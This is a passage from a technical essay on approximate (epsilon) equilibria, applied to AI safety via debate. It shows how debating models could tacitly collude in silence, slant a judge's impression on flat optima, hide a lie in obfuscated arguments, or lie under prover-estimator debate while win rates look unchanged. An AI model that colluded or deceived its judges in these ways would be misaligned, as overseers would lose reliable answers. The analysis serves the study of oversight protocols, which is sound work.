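| 10 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 20 | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

These numbers assume an ex ante tolerance. A player who reaches the last round and cooperates there with probability 1/4 gives up 0.25, however unlikely she was to get there. Under the contemporaneous tolerance of Mailath and colleagues, the plan therefore needs a tolerance of 0.25 however long the game is. For pure profiles, any contemporaneous tolerance below 1 excludes cooperation in dilemmas of every length, so the stronger claim holds for that family of games.

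### Convergence to an equilibrium of another game

The convergence theorem applies only to a fixed game, so it doesn't cover trigger strategies, which need a longer game as the tolerance shrinks. They approach an exact equilibrium of the infinitely repeated dilemma instead. Fudenberg and Levine's 1983 theorem in *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games* covers such cases, and it is easy to see why it holds when players discount future payoffs.

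Suppose we take an exact equilibrium of the infinite game and stop play after T rounds. If a player can now gain by changing strategy, the same change must have lost her at least as much in the rounds we removed, because otherwise it would have been profitable in the infinite game. With a discount factor δ and payoffs that vary by at most R per round, those rounds can make a difference of at most

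R × δᵀ / (1 − δ).

The shortened strategies are therefore an epsilon-equilibrium at that tolerance. In the dilemma, R is 5, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the tolerance is 0.26 for 50 rounds and 0.0013 for 100 rounds.

The converse also holds. Suppose approximate equilibria of longer and longer finite versions of the game converge while their tolerances shrink to zero. If a player could gain by deviating from the limit in the infinite game, the same deviation would gain almost as much in a long enough finite version. That gain would eventually exceed the tolerance, so the limit must be an exact equilibrium of the infinite game.

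This explains a difference between the dilemma and Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining game, in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value with each delay. With a known last round, each game has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium. Without a known last round, the bargaining game still has a single equilibrium, but the dilemma has many if the players are patient.

The distant end of a game affects its beginning much less in bargaining than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the bargaining game has 50 rounds and a discount factor of 0.9. Even if the last proposer got nothing instead of everything, the first proposer's share would change by less than 0.6 percent of the sum. Now suppose that in a 50-round dilemma with the same discount factor, each player gets a bonus of 2 for mutual cooperation in the last round if nobody has defected before. The bonus is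 worth only about 0.01 at the start, but it makes cooperation in all 50 rounds an exact equilibrium. A small tolerance has the same effect as the bonus, so the long finite dilemma has many approximate equilibria and the infinite dilemma has many exact ones.

In *Limit Games and Limit Equilibria*, Fudenberg and Levine (1986) give a necessary and sufficient condition for an equilibrium to be the limit of epsilon-equilibria of games in which players have fewer strategies. The limit may require approximate equilibria because the smaller games may have no exact ones. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the only exact equilibrium gives each move a probability of 1/3, so the game has no exact equilibrium if players can set probabilities only in tenths.

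In rock-paper-scissors, two players who must choose probabilities in tenths can't play the exact equilibrium, which gives each move probability 1/3. But they can both play rock with probability 0.4 and the other two moves with probability 0.3 each. If a win counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, either player could then gain only 0.05 by always playing paper. With probabilities in hundredths, they can play 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, which reduces the possible gain to 0.005. As the steps become finer, these approximate equilibria converge to the exact one.

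### How small the tolerance may have to be

An epsilon-equilibrium almost satisfies the conditions for an exact equilibrium, but it need not be near one. In *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, Yannakakis (2008) draws this distinction for every problem of solving an equation of the form x = F(x), which is the kind of equation Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium.

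A simple example is an experiment that someone repeats until it succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance x of eventual success satisfies x = q + (1 − q)x. The only solution is x = 1. But if q is one in a billion, x = 0 satisfies the equation to within one billionth, although it is as far from the true probability as possible.

Etessami and Yannakakis show how large the gap can be in games. Let n be the size of a game, meaning the number of binary digits needed to write it down. They construct games with three or more players and a single exact equilibrium in which some approximate equilibria are at a distance of almost 1 from it, even at a tolerance of

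ε = 1 / 2^(2^(nᶜ)),

where c is a positive constant. Distance here is the largest difference in the probability of any one strategy, so it can't exceed 1. The tolerance is doubly exponentially small, and even writing it down in binary takes exponentially many digits.

Such small numbers arise from repeated squaring. Squaring 1/2 ten times in a row gives a number with 308 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. The games in Etessami and Yannakakis's construction do this kind of arithmetic in their equilibrium probabilities, and each extra operation adds only a few strategies. With three players, a player's expected payoff can depend on the product of the other two players' probabilities, so these games can multiply probabilities in a way that two-player games can't.

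The construction then compares two of the resulting numbers. In the exact equilibrium, one strategy has probability zero or almost 1, depending on which number is larger. If the numbers are extremely close, a player who makes the wrong choice loses almost nothing, so even a tiny tolerance permits the mistake.

Robert Anderson proved several "almost implies near" theorems, which show when an approximate solution must be close to an exact one. As Etessami and Yannakakis explain, the theorems concern one function at a time, which corresponds to one game. For certain smooth functions, Anderson found that the tolerance needed to guarantee a given distance from an exact solution is proportional to that distance, but the constant of proportionality can shrink enormously from one game to the next.

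For two players, they prove a more favorable result: the number of binary digits in the required tolerance grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the number of digits in the desired distance. The tolerance can still be tiny, since a thousand binary digits can express one of about 10⁻³⁰¹. The size of a game also depends on its whole payoff table, which has an entry for every combination of complete plans, and each player in a three-round dilemma already has more than two million plans. The ten- and twenty-round dilemmas in the table above have only two players, but they still need extremely small tolerances.

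One also can't always compute an exact equilibrium and compare it with how players behave. Etessami and Yannakakis show that, with three or more players, estimating even one equilibrium probability to within any fixed error below 1/2 is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem. This is true even when the game has only one equilibrium. The square-root sum problem asks whether the square roots of given whole numbers add up to more than another whole number. It has been an open question since the 1970s whether the answer always has a short, easily checked proof.

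### Games in which approximate equilibria stay close

Etessami and Yannakakis designed the games above as worst cases. In many small games, approximate equilibria are much closer to exact ones. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Awasthi and colleagues call a game (ε, Δ)-approximation stable if it has an exact equilibrium within distance Δ of every ε-equilibrium. No two profiles are more than 1 apart, so every game meets the definition when Δ is 1, and the condition is informative only when Δ is small.

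In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. At a tolerance of 0.01, both players must choose each side within about 0.01 of half the time. In rock-paper-scissors, the same tolerance keeps them within 0.04 of the exact equilibrium. Awasthi and colleagues construct larger games in which the two payoffs always add up to 1, and prove that a tolerance of Δ²/32 keeps players within Δ of exact equilibrium. By this formula, a tolerance of about 0.0003 guarantees a distance of at most 0.1.

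In a stable game, an analyst can predict behavior even if the players' responses are only approximately optimal. But the definition of stability assumes that approximate equilibria are close to exact ones, so anyone arguing that players will be honest in a particular game would still have to prove that the game is stable.

For a game with a small payoff table, one can check stability by calculation. The two-by-two game from the first section, rescaled to payoffs between 0 and 1, is stable with a Δ of 0.02 at a tolerance of 0.0016, but Δ rises to 1 at a tolerance of 0.0017. An analyst who slightly underestimates the players' tolerance could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

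The calculation also works with estimated payoffs if it allows for estimation error. If no estimate is off by more than η, any epsilon-equilibrium of the true game is an approximate equilibrium of the estimated game at a tolerance of ε + 2η. If the estimated game is stable at that tolerance, every epsilon-equilibrium of the true game lies within Δ of a single known profile. The true game's exact equilibria also lie within Δ of that profile, so every epsilon-equilibrium is within 2Δ of an exact one.

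Nobody can carry out this calculation over all profiles for a game whose strategies are neural networks. Observing play doesn't replace it, because stability is a claim about every approximate equilibrium, and ten training runs that end in similar behavior cover at most ten of them. Awasthi and colleagues point out that it is easy to check how much players could gain by deviating, at least when one has the payoff table, but it may be hard to determine how far they are from an exact equilibrium. Proving stability in a large game therefore requires an argument from the structure of the payoffs.

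### The margin bound

For oversight, such an argument only has to show a limit on how often a player is dishonest. It doesn't have to show that the whole strategy profile is close to an exact equilibrium.

Divide a player's strategies into honest and dishonest ones, and let y be the strategy that the opponent actually uses. Suppose some honest strategy h earns at least m more against y than any dishonest strategy does. This m is the margin. If the player's current strategy is dishonest with probability p, she can switch to h in exactly those cases and change nothing else. She then gains at least p × m. In an epsilon-equilibrium no player can gain more than ε, so p × m ≤ ε and therefore

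p ≤ ε / m.

With a tolerance of 0.01 and a margin of 0.5, the player is dishonest with probability at most 0.02. With the same tolerance and a margin of 0.001, the bound is 10, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1. If each dishonest strategy earns exactly 0.001 less than the best honest one, the player can always be dishonest and lose only a tenth of what the tolerance permits. The bound is informative only when the margin is larger than the tolerance.

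Changing the units of reward doesn't help, because it multiplies the margin and the tolerance by the same factor. *Computing Nash Equilibria* also notes that the tolerance depends on the scale of rewards. A developer has to increase the reward for honesty relative to dishonesty or make training obtain a larger share of the available reward.

The margin also depends on the opponent. In every exact equilibrium of the 200-round dilemma, both players defect in every round. But against a partner with a trigger strategy, permanent defection earns 396 points less than full cooperation. Its margin over cooperation is negative, so the bound doesn't rule out cooperation between two trigger players.

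If one player has an action that beats the others by some margin whatever the opponents do, it may be possible to establish the other players' margins step by step. In the original units of the two-by-two game, Down earns at least 1 more than Up whatever the column player does, so at a tolerance of 0.16 the row player plays Up with probability at most 16 percent. Right then earns at least 0.56 more than Left, so the column player plays Left with probability at most 29 percent. This raises Down's margin to at least 7.4 and lowers the limit on Up to about 2 percent. After another round, Up and Left both have probabilities below 2 percent.

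At a tolerance of 0.17, the argument fails at the second step. If the row player plays Up 17 percent of the time, Left earns slightly more than Right, so nothing limits how often the column player chooses it. This is why the largest possible distance from the exact equilibrium jumps near a tolerance of 1/6.

In a protocol that covers many questions, the bound also depends on what counts as a dishonest strategy. Suppose the payoff is the average over 1,000 questions and each lie lowers the payoff on its question by 0.5. A plan that lies exactly once earns only 0.0005 less than one that never lies, so a tolerance of 0.01 doesn't limit how often a player chooses a plan that includes a lie. It does limit the average share of questions on which the player lies to at most 2 percent, as in the first section.

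A well-supported equilibrium, in which every strategy a player uses must come within ε of the best, rules out more when the margin is large. For a single question with a margin of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.01, it rules out dishonesty completely instead of limiting it to 2 percent. With a margin of 0.001, it may still allow the player to lie every time.

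## What a zero-sum payoff fixes and what it leaves open

Players in a prisoner's dilemma have a shared interest in cooperating, because each earns 3 per round when both cooperate and 1 when neither does. Debaters usually have no such interest. Irving and colleagues reward each debater only for winning, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues define one debater's payoff as the negative of the other's. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), one debater's payoff is the probability that the verifier accepts the claim, and the other's is the probability that it doesn't. Those payoffs sum to 1, but subtracting one half from each makes the game zero-sum. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) describes the debate setting as "predominantly captured by zero-sum games".

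With a zero-sum payoff, debaters cannot both profit from cooperating. But in an approximate equilibrium they can still act together in ways that no exact equilibrium allows, and lose almost nothing by doing so.

### Payoffs stay near the value

Write u(x, y) for player 1's expected payoff, so that player 2 gets −u(x, y), and let v be the value of the game to player 1. Player 1 has a strategy x\* that earns her at least v whatever player 2 does, and player 2 has a strategy y\* that holds her to at most v whatever she does. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) proves that the pairs (x\*, y\*) of such strategies are exactly the Nash equilibria of a finite zero-sum game, so player 1's payoff is v in every exact equilibrium.

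Now let (x, y) be an epsilon-equilibrium. Player 1 could switch to x\* and earn at least v. Since she can gain at most ε by switching, she must already earn at least v − ε. Player 2 could switch to y\* and hold her to v, so he must already be holding her to at most v + ε. Therefore

v − ε ≤ u(x, y) ≤ v + ε.

The lower limit has a counterpart in every finite two-player game. As *Absorbing Blackwell Games* (2022) notes, each player in an epsilon-equilibrium earns at least what she could secure against a hostile opponent, minus ε. In the dilemma she can secure 1, but she can still earn 3. In a zero-sum game, a lower limit on one player's payoff also sets an upper limit on the other's.

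The ultimatum game has no such maximum. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* points out that offers of $5.00 and $0.05 are both compatible with approximate equilibrium at a tolerance of $0.99, so the proposer may keep $5.00 or $9.95. In a zero-sum game with the same tolerance, a player's payoffs in two approximate equilibria could differ by at most $1.98.

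Each strategy in an epsilon-equilibrium is also nearly safe if the opponent switches strategies. If player 1 keeps x and player 2 switches to anything else, he gains at most ε, so she loses at most ε. Her payoff before the switch was at least v − ε, so x guarantees her at least v − 2ε.

A small example reaches this limit. Player 1 can either take 0 for certain or gamble and lose 1 if player 2 chooses Left or 2 if he chooses Right. The value is 0. If she gambles and he chooses Left, each could gain 1 by switching, so the profile is an approximate equilibrium only if the tolerance is at least 1, while gambling guarantees her only −2.

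The two players cannot both be this exploitable at once. The duality gap is the sum of what each player could gain by switching strategies, and it equals the total amount by which the two strategies' guarantees fall short of the game's value. In an epsilon-equilibrium the gap is at most 2ε, as *A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2025) notes. So if one player's strategy falls short by the full 2ε, the other's must be exactly optimal, as Left is in the example. A gap of at most ε is enough to make a profile an epsilon-equilibrium.

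In a zero-sum game, each player's strategy in an epsilon-equilibrium falls at most 2ε short of guaranteeing the game's value. Combining strategies from two different epsilon-equilibria therefore gives an epsilon-equilibrium with a tolerance of at most 4ε. This bound can fail in games that are not zero-sum. In the two-by-two table of the first section, (Up, Left) requires a tolerance of 1 and (Down, Right) requires none, but (Up, Right) requires 49.

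These bounds apply directly to debate. Suppose a claim is true and some strategy wins the debate about it with probability at least c against every opponent. In doubly-efficient debate, where payoffs depend only on the verdict, the verifier accepts that claim with probability at least c − ε in every epsilon-equilibrium.

A payoff near the game's value doesn't show that the players are near equilibrium. If one model plays both sides under symmetric rules, each side wins half the debates on average, however badly the model argues. To find out whether play is nearly optimal, a developer has to search for strategies that would beat it.

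### Exactly optimal answers can differ

Even with a tolerance of zero, the game's value may not determine what debaters say. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyzes a model in which two debaters each answer a question with a number between 0 and 1, then take turns revealing facts to a judge who will hear only a few. The judge forms an estimate from those facts. The debater whose answer is closer to the estimate gains the difference between the two answers' distances from it, and the other debater loses the same amount. A coin toss decides who speaks first.

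For example, suppose there are two pairs of documents, and a claim is true if both documents in at least one pair are genuine. The judge thinks each of the four documents has an independent one-half chance of being genuine. In fact all four are genuine, so the correct answer is 1. Each debater may reveal one document.

If the debater with the higher answer speaks last, she reveals the partner of the document already shown, and the judge becomes certain that the claim is true. If she speaks first, her opponent reveals a document from the other pair. Each pair then has an even chance of being complete, so the judge's estimate is 0.75.

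Every answer from 0.75 to 1 is therefore optimal. If two answers lie in this range, the debater defending the higher one wins the difference between them when she speaks last and loses the same amount when she speaks first. Kovařík and Carey prove that, in general, the optimal answers are exactly those between the two estimates. Both estimates equal the truth if each debater can reveal enough facts to settle the question alone. In the example, two documents each would be enough, because the judge would then see all four.

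A tolerance adds little to this freedom. If the arguments that follow are optimal, a debater who answers outside the range loses exactly the distance between her answer and the range. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore allows an answer as low as 0.74, and the exact equilibrium already allows the other 0.25 of possible error.

### Silence in every round

In the document example, a small tolerance permits only a small change in conduct. Repetition can make the change much larger. Suppose two debaters play T rounds, and in each round both decide at the same time whether to object to something the other has said or to stay silent. Each sees afterwards what the other did. The payoffs in a round are:

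| | Object | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Object** | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **Stay silent** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Objecting earns 1 more than staying silent, whatever the other debater does. A debater who always objects never loses a point, so each can guarantee at least 0, which is the value of the game.

Neither debater is ever silent when both play an exact equilibrium. In an exact equilibrium of a zero-sum game, each strategy must secure the game's value against every opponent, including one who always objects. A debater who is ever silent against that opponent loses a point and can never win it back. So each debater objects as long as the other has always objected. Both therefore object in round 1, then in round 2, and so on to the end.

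Now suppose both debaters use trigger strategies, with silence replacing cooperation and objecting replacing defection. Both stay silent throughout and earn 0. A debater who objects first gains 1 point in that round and nothing afterwards, because her opponent then objects too. The profile is therefore an epsilon-equilibrium with a tolerance of 1/T in average payoff per round. With 200 rounds, that is 0.005, or 0.25% of the range of payoffs.

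The threat works differently here than in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who defects early loses the earnings from later cooperation. Silence earns the debaters nothing, so they have no reason to begin it, and a debater who breaks it gains the same single point in round 1 as in round 200. The threat only stops her from collecting a point in every round, which leaves her with almost no reason to break the silence.

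Debaters who stay silent get the same average payoff as debaters who object in every round. Testing each silent debater against the strongest possible opponent reveals little more, because that opponent can object once while the debater is still silent and gain 1 point over 200 rounds. But when both debaters stay silent, a judge who needs objections to find mistakes hears none.

### The total tolerance limits silence

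The zero-sum payoff does restrict silence if one looks at the total number of points forgone. In every epsilon-equilibrium of this game, the probability that anyone is ever silent is at most

2εT,

where ε is the average tolerance, so that εT is the total.

To see why, suppose each debater separately faces an opponent who always objects. Each debater loses a point for every silence, and their expected losses add up to at most the duality gap, which is at most 2εT points in total. The probability that either would ever be silent against such an opponent is therefore at most 2εT. When the two debaters face each other, each sees only objections until the first silence, so the probability that either is ever silent is also at most 2εT.

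In the silence game, certain silence in round 1 requires a total tolerance of at least one half, however many rounds follow. This is far more than was needed in the dilemma, where under the randomized plan of the previous section, a total tolerance of four millionths was enough for one player to cooperate with certainty in round 1 of a ten-round game. If nobody randomizes in the silence game, even one silent round requires a total tolerance of 1, which is also enough for silence in every round.

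The protection disappears when the tolerance applies to the average payoff and the game is long. At an average tolerance of 0.0001, the chance of any silence is at most 4 percent over 200 rounds. Over 5,000 rounds the bound reaches 100 percent and so rules nothing out, and with 10,000 rounds complete silence is possible. A contemporaneous tolerance below 1 on the total remaining payoff rules out silence in pure profiles however long the game is, just as it rules out cooperation in the dilemma.

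### A small bonus for staying silent

So far, the debaters have nothing to gain from silence. That changes if the game is not exactly zero-sum. For example, a developer might subtract 0.02 from each debater's payoff, for the computation used, in any round where at least one of them speaks. This gives the debaters the same incentives as a bonus of 0.02 each when both stay silent.

With the bonus, a debater still earns at least 0.98 more in a round by objecting than by staying silent, so the last-round argument from the dilemma still rules out silence in any exact equilibrium. But under the trigger strategies, each debater now earns 4 points over 200 silent rounds, and a debater who breaks the silence early loses points.

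| First objection | Total gain without the bonus | Total gain with a bonus of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Round 101 | 1 | −1 |
| Round 151 | 1 | 0 |
| Round 200 | 1 | 0.98 |

The game is now a prisoner's dilemma in which silence is cooperation. The required tolerance falls only slightly, from 0.005 to 0.0049 per round, but both debaters now prefer a silent debate to one full of objections, and each has a reason to stay silent until near the end.

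An observer could not detect the arrangement from win rates. A bonus of at most 0.02 per round changes a debater's gain from switching strategies by at most 0.02 per round. Any ε-equilibrium of the game with the bonus is therefore an (ε + 0.02)-equilibrium of the original game, so the points that debaters win from each other still average within ε + 0.02 of the original game's value, and in the silent profile the average equals that value exactly.

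Kovařík and Carey mention a more drastic departure from zero-sum payoffs. The judge may have to run a real-world experiment to check an argument, and an experiment with dangerous side effects could bypass the debate and directly determine both debaters' payoffs, which would then not have to add up to zero.

### Why memory matters

The silent debaters must remember earlier rounds. If a debater's behavior doesn't depend on the past, an objection in one round can't cause one in a later round. Her opponent can then object every time and gain a point for each round in which he would have been silent. The margin bound applies with a margin of 1, so on average he is silent in at most a fraction ε of rounds. With 200 rounds and a tolerance of ε = 0.005, each debater is silent in at most one round on average, instead of all 200.

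With the bonus, objecting still gains at least 0.98 in each round against a debater who ignores the past, so the limit rises only from ε to ε/0.98.

The argument therefore doesn't apply to separate debates without memory. Irving and colleagues considered debaters that carry information from one debate to the next, and argued that this doesn't change optimal play because the game is zero-sum. A debater who treats each debate as separate can guarantee the game's value in every one, and using memory can't guarantee more. But this claim is about exact optimal play. In an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of 1/T on the average payoff over T debates, two debaters with memory can stay silent in all of them.

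Debaters can normally read the whole exchange within a single debate, so the transcript of a debate with many turns serves as their memory. But a debate usually has far fewer turns than a training run has debates, so silence within one debate requires a larger tolerance. If each of ten turns offers one chance to object, complete silence requires an average tolerance of 0.1 per turn, or 5 percent of the range of payoffs. A developer who wants to prevent such silence should therefore worry more about debaters with a record of past debates than about those that see only the current one.

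### Flat optima

In the silence game, a debater gives up a full point, and the loss looks small only because the game has so many rounds. A loss can also be small because the payoff hardly changes near its maximum. The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen used this in 1985 to explain how firms whose mistakes cost them very little can still cause large changes in the economy.

Suppose a payoff depends smoothly on some choice, such as a price, and the best choice is not at the edge of the possible range. The payoff curve is then level at its peak. A deviation of size s from the best choice costs about

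c × s²,

where c depends on how sharply the curve bends. Halving the deviation cuts the loss to a quarter.

For example, a firm with no costs sells 1 − p units at price p. Its profit is highest at a price of 0.5. Demand then rises so that the firm can sell 1.1 − p units, and the best price becomes 0.55. If the firm keeps the old price, its profit is 0.3000 instead of 0.3025, a loss of less than 1 percent. But it sells 0.60 units instead of 0.55, which is 9 percent more. The firm has little reason to change its price, even though its choice noticeably affects its customers and suppliers.

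Akerlof and Yellen called such behavior near-rational. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* applies the idea to a competitive economy in which changes in demand would affect only prices under full rationality. If some firms instead expand hiring and production whenever demand rises, they lose little, but total output fluctuates with demand.

When the optimum is flat, the developer must reduce the tolerance a hundredfold to reduce the allowed deviation tenfold. If c is 1, for example, a tolerance of 0.01 allows a deviation of 0.1, and a tolerance of 0.0001 still allows one of 0.01. The margin bound doesn't help limit small deviations, because the payoff margin between neighboring choices is close to zero.

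In a finite game, a player's expected payoff is linear in her own probabilities, so it has no rounded peak, though it can be flat. In matching pennies, every mix of heads and tails earns the same against an opponent who randomizes evenly. The player's only reason to randomize evenly herself is that her opponent could otherwise exploit her, so the definition of an epsilon-equilibrium must limit how much each player could gain by switching strategies.

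*Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* reports an experiment by Holt and Goeree that shows how sensitive play can be in such a game. They raised one player's prize for one kind of match from 80 to 320, so the game was no longer zero-sum. In the exact equilibrium, this player still randomizes evenly, because the opponent chooses the side that risks the large payout only 12.5 percent of the time. In the experiment, opponents chose it 16 percent of the time. This small difference made one option worth about 85 and the other about 74, and players took the better one 96 percent of the time, instead of the 50 percent predicted by the equilibrium.

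In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who deviates slightly from a flat optimum loses little, and the opponent gains exactly that amount. Any larger effect must fall on someone whose interests the payoffs leave out. In a debate, that could be the judge or the people who rely on the answer.

Suppose a debater slants her account of a risk by an amount s, which lowers her chance of winning by s² but shifts the judge's impression of the risk by s. If an approximate equilibrium tolerates a loss of up to 0.01 in her chance of winning, she can shift that impression by up to 0.1. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that near-optimal debate strategies can produce transcripts that convey different things while the verdict stays correct.

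A judge could remove the flat optimum by deducting a fixed amount for any slant. The margin bound would then limit how often a debater slants her account. But the judge would have to notice even the slightest slant, and any that the judge missed would lower the debater's payoff as little as before.

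## How much suboptimality debate protocols can tolerate

A debater can mislead a judge with a slanted account whose slant the judge doesn't notice, or with a plain falsehood that the judge would recognize at once but the debate never reaches. The chance that the debate reaches the falsehood determines how much a debater loses on average by lying, and so how close to optimal the debaters must be before lying becomes rare.

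### One false leaf among 1,024

Suppose a model answers a question and defends its answer by splitting it into four claims, all of which must hold. It splits each of these into four more, and so on for five levels. This produces a tree with 4⁵ = 1,024 leaves, each simple enough for the judge to check. In a debate, the challenger picks one of the four claims at each level, and the judge checks only the leaf reached after five picks. The model wins if that leaf is true.

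A model that gives the correct answer, with a tree in which every leaf is true, always wins. Suppose instead that the model gives the wrong answer and hides the error in a single false leaf. A challenger who doesn't know where that leaf is can only guess. Each guess has a 1/4 chance of staying on the path to the false leaf, so he reaches it with probability 1/1,024, and the model wins with probability 1,023/1,024.

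A model that lies on every such question is therefore within 0.001 of its best possible win rate. The challenger can't do better than guessing, so the two strategies form an epsilon-equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.001. In an exact equilibrium the model never lies, because only honesty guarantees it a win against every challenger.

All this depends on the challenger not knowing where the false leaf is. If he could rule out two of the four claims at every level, he would catch the lie with probability 1/32, and lying would lower the model's expected payoff by about 0.03. If he knew exactly where the false leaf was, he would go straight to it, and the model would always lose by lying.

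The challenger's ignorance also affects what counts as an equilibrium. For any given tree, some sequence of five picks leads to the false leaf, so a better strategy exists, but the challenger has no way to find it. An equilibrium of such a game is therefore informative only if the alternatives are strategies the models could compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the debaters' strategies in this way.

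### Obfuscated arguments

A challenger can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example. Let N be the product of two large primes. Both models can use a fast test to determine that N is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. A dishonest model can claim that N is prime, split the possible factors into ranges, and claim that no range contains a factor. To find the false claim, the challenger would have to start factoring N, but nobody knows an efficient way to do that, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

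If N has 2,048 binary digits, there are about 2¹⁰²⁴ candidates up to its square root, and exactly one of them is a prime factor. Splitting them four ways at each level takes 512 levels to reach single numbers. A challenger who guesses catches the lie with probability 1/4⁵¹², which is effectively zero.

Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Li and colleagues credit Beth Barnes with pointing it out in 2020, after it had come up in experiments. The challenger can't just tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest challenger could say the same about a correct argument.

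### Repeating the debate

One remedy is to run the debate many times on the same question and count the question as lost if the model loses any run. With 4,714 independent runs, the challenger has a 99 percent chance of catching the lie at least once. Lying then lowers the model's expected payoff by 0.99 instead of 0.001, so by the margin bound, a model within 0.001 of optimal can lie on only about 0.1 percent of such questions.

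The rule that one loss decides the question is essential, because if the developer instead rewarded the model for its average result over the 4,714 runs, lying would still lower its reward by only 1/1,024.

With repetition, the judge in this example checks 4,714 leaves, many of them more than once, although checking each of the 1,024 leaves once would catch the lie with certainty. Repetition also requires an extremely reliable judge. If he wrongly rejected one true leaf in 1,000, an honest model would lose at least one of its 4,714 runs 99 percent of the time, about as often as a dishonest model would.

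### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a protocol in 2025 that doesn't require the challenger to find the flaw, and corrected its main theorem in July 2026. One debater, the prover, answers the question and splits claims into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
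2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims. She also says whether the estimator's probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. These new probabilities imply a probability for the claim itself, which may differ from the one the estimator gave before. On average, the prover gains the difference if she named its direction correctly and loses it if she named the wrong direction. She gets nothing if she said "about right".
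5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the debate continues with that one. At a leaf, the judge's verdict replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

The game is zero-sum, and its rewards grow each round by a factor of ρ, which measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. An argument is ρ-stable if small errors in the subclaims cause an error at most ρ times as large in the conclusion. For example, if each subclaim has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ percent chance. For a claim that needs all four of its subclaims, ρ is 4.

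Let d be the depth of the tree. The judge's verdict at the end can change the payoffs by up to 1, the round before it by up to 1/ρ, and the first round by up to 1/ρᵈ. Before the first round, the prover also earns 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if a random draw from the estimator's initial probability matches her answer.

In the tree with 1,024 leaves, ρ is 4 and d is 5, so this initial reward is 1/4,096. Suppose the prover falsely answers yes, and the estimator knows the answer is wrong but not where the mistake is. He gives the answer a probability of zero, so she gets no initial reward. He then says that exactly one of the four subclaims is false, with each equally likely. This is consistent with his earlier answer, so again she gains nothing.

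The prover picks one of the subclaims, which the estimator has given a probability of 3/4. When she splits it, he gives each part a probability of 15/16, and by the time they reach a leaf his estimate is 1,023/1,024. If the prover doesn't know where the false leaf is either, this estimate is exactly right given what she knows. She can't expect to profit by calling it too high or too low, so her average payoff is zero.

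Now suppose that yes is the correct answer and every leaf is true. If the estimator admits this from the start, the prover earns the initial reward of 1/4,096. If he pretends to doubt the answer and gives the same estimates as before, she loses that reward but can gain 1/1,024, four times as much, by calling his estimate for the leaf too low. The estimator therefore loses more than he gains by pretending to doubt.

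The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round because a false estimate for the main claim can be consistent with errors ρ times smaller in the subclaims. After d rounds, the error may have shrunk by a factor of ρᵈ. The last round's reward must be large enough that the prover gains more from the remaining error than she lost at the start.

### The tolerance in the theorem

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds on the prover's payoff. If she knows the answers to all her subclaims and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ by being honest, whatever the estimator does. If instead she answers wrongly on a fraction w of questions, some strategy for the estimator limits her average payoff to

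(1 − w)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + κ,

where κ is a small amount that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation.

The main result about equilibrium follows from these bounds. Let ε be the tolerance and let β be a parameter for the share of errors the developer accepts. If

ε < β/ρᵈ⁺¹,

then in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover leads, she answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5β.

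The factor of 5 comes from adding up the slack in the argument. The estimator may be up to ε short of his best response, so a prover who errs on a fraction w of questions can earn up to (1 − w)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + κ + ε. By being honest she would earn at least (1 − 2β)/ρᵈ⁺¹, where 2β allows for questions on which she lacks a suitable argument. She forgoes at most ε, so

w ≤ 2β + (κ + 2ε) × ρᵈ⁺¹.

The theorem sets κ to β/ρᵈ⁺¹. With ε below the same amount, the right-hand side is less than 5β.

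With ρ = 4, d = 5 and β = 0.02, the tolerance must be below 0.02/4,096, or about 0.000005, to guarantee that the prover answers more than 90 percent of questions correctly. Guaranteeing 99 percent would require a tolerance ten times smaller.

The theorem also requires that the prover know the answers to her subclaims on all but a fraction β/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions, and that her arguments be ρ-stable on all but the same fraction. In the example, each condition may fail on only about five questions in a million.

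### When the prover can always lie

A better proof might allow a somewhat larger tolerance, but not by much. Suppose the prover answers every question wrongly and then says "about right" in every round. She neither gains nor loses anything in those rounds, and the initial reward is never negative, so she earns at least zero. If the estimator always chooses his best response, no prover can earn more than 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ + κ. The dishonest prover therefore falls short of the best possible reward by at most that amount, so her strategy is part of an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium at any tolerance at least that large.

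The table shows both limits for β = 0.02, with κ as in the theorem.

| ρ | d | More than 90% of answers correct if the tolerance is below | A prover can always lie if the tolerance is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.0003 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.000005 | 0.00025 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
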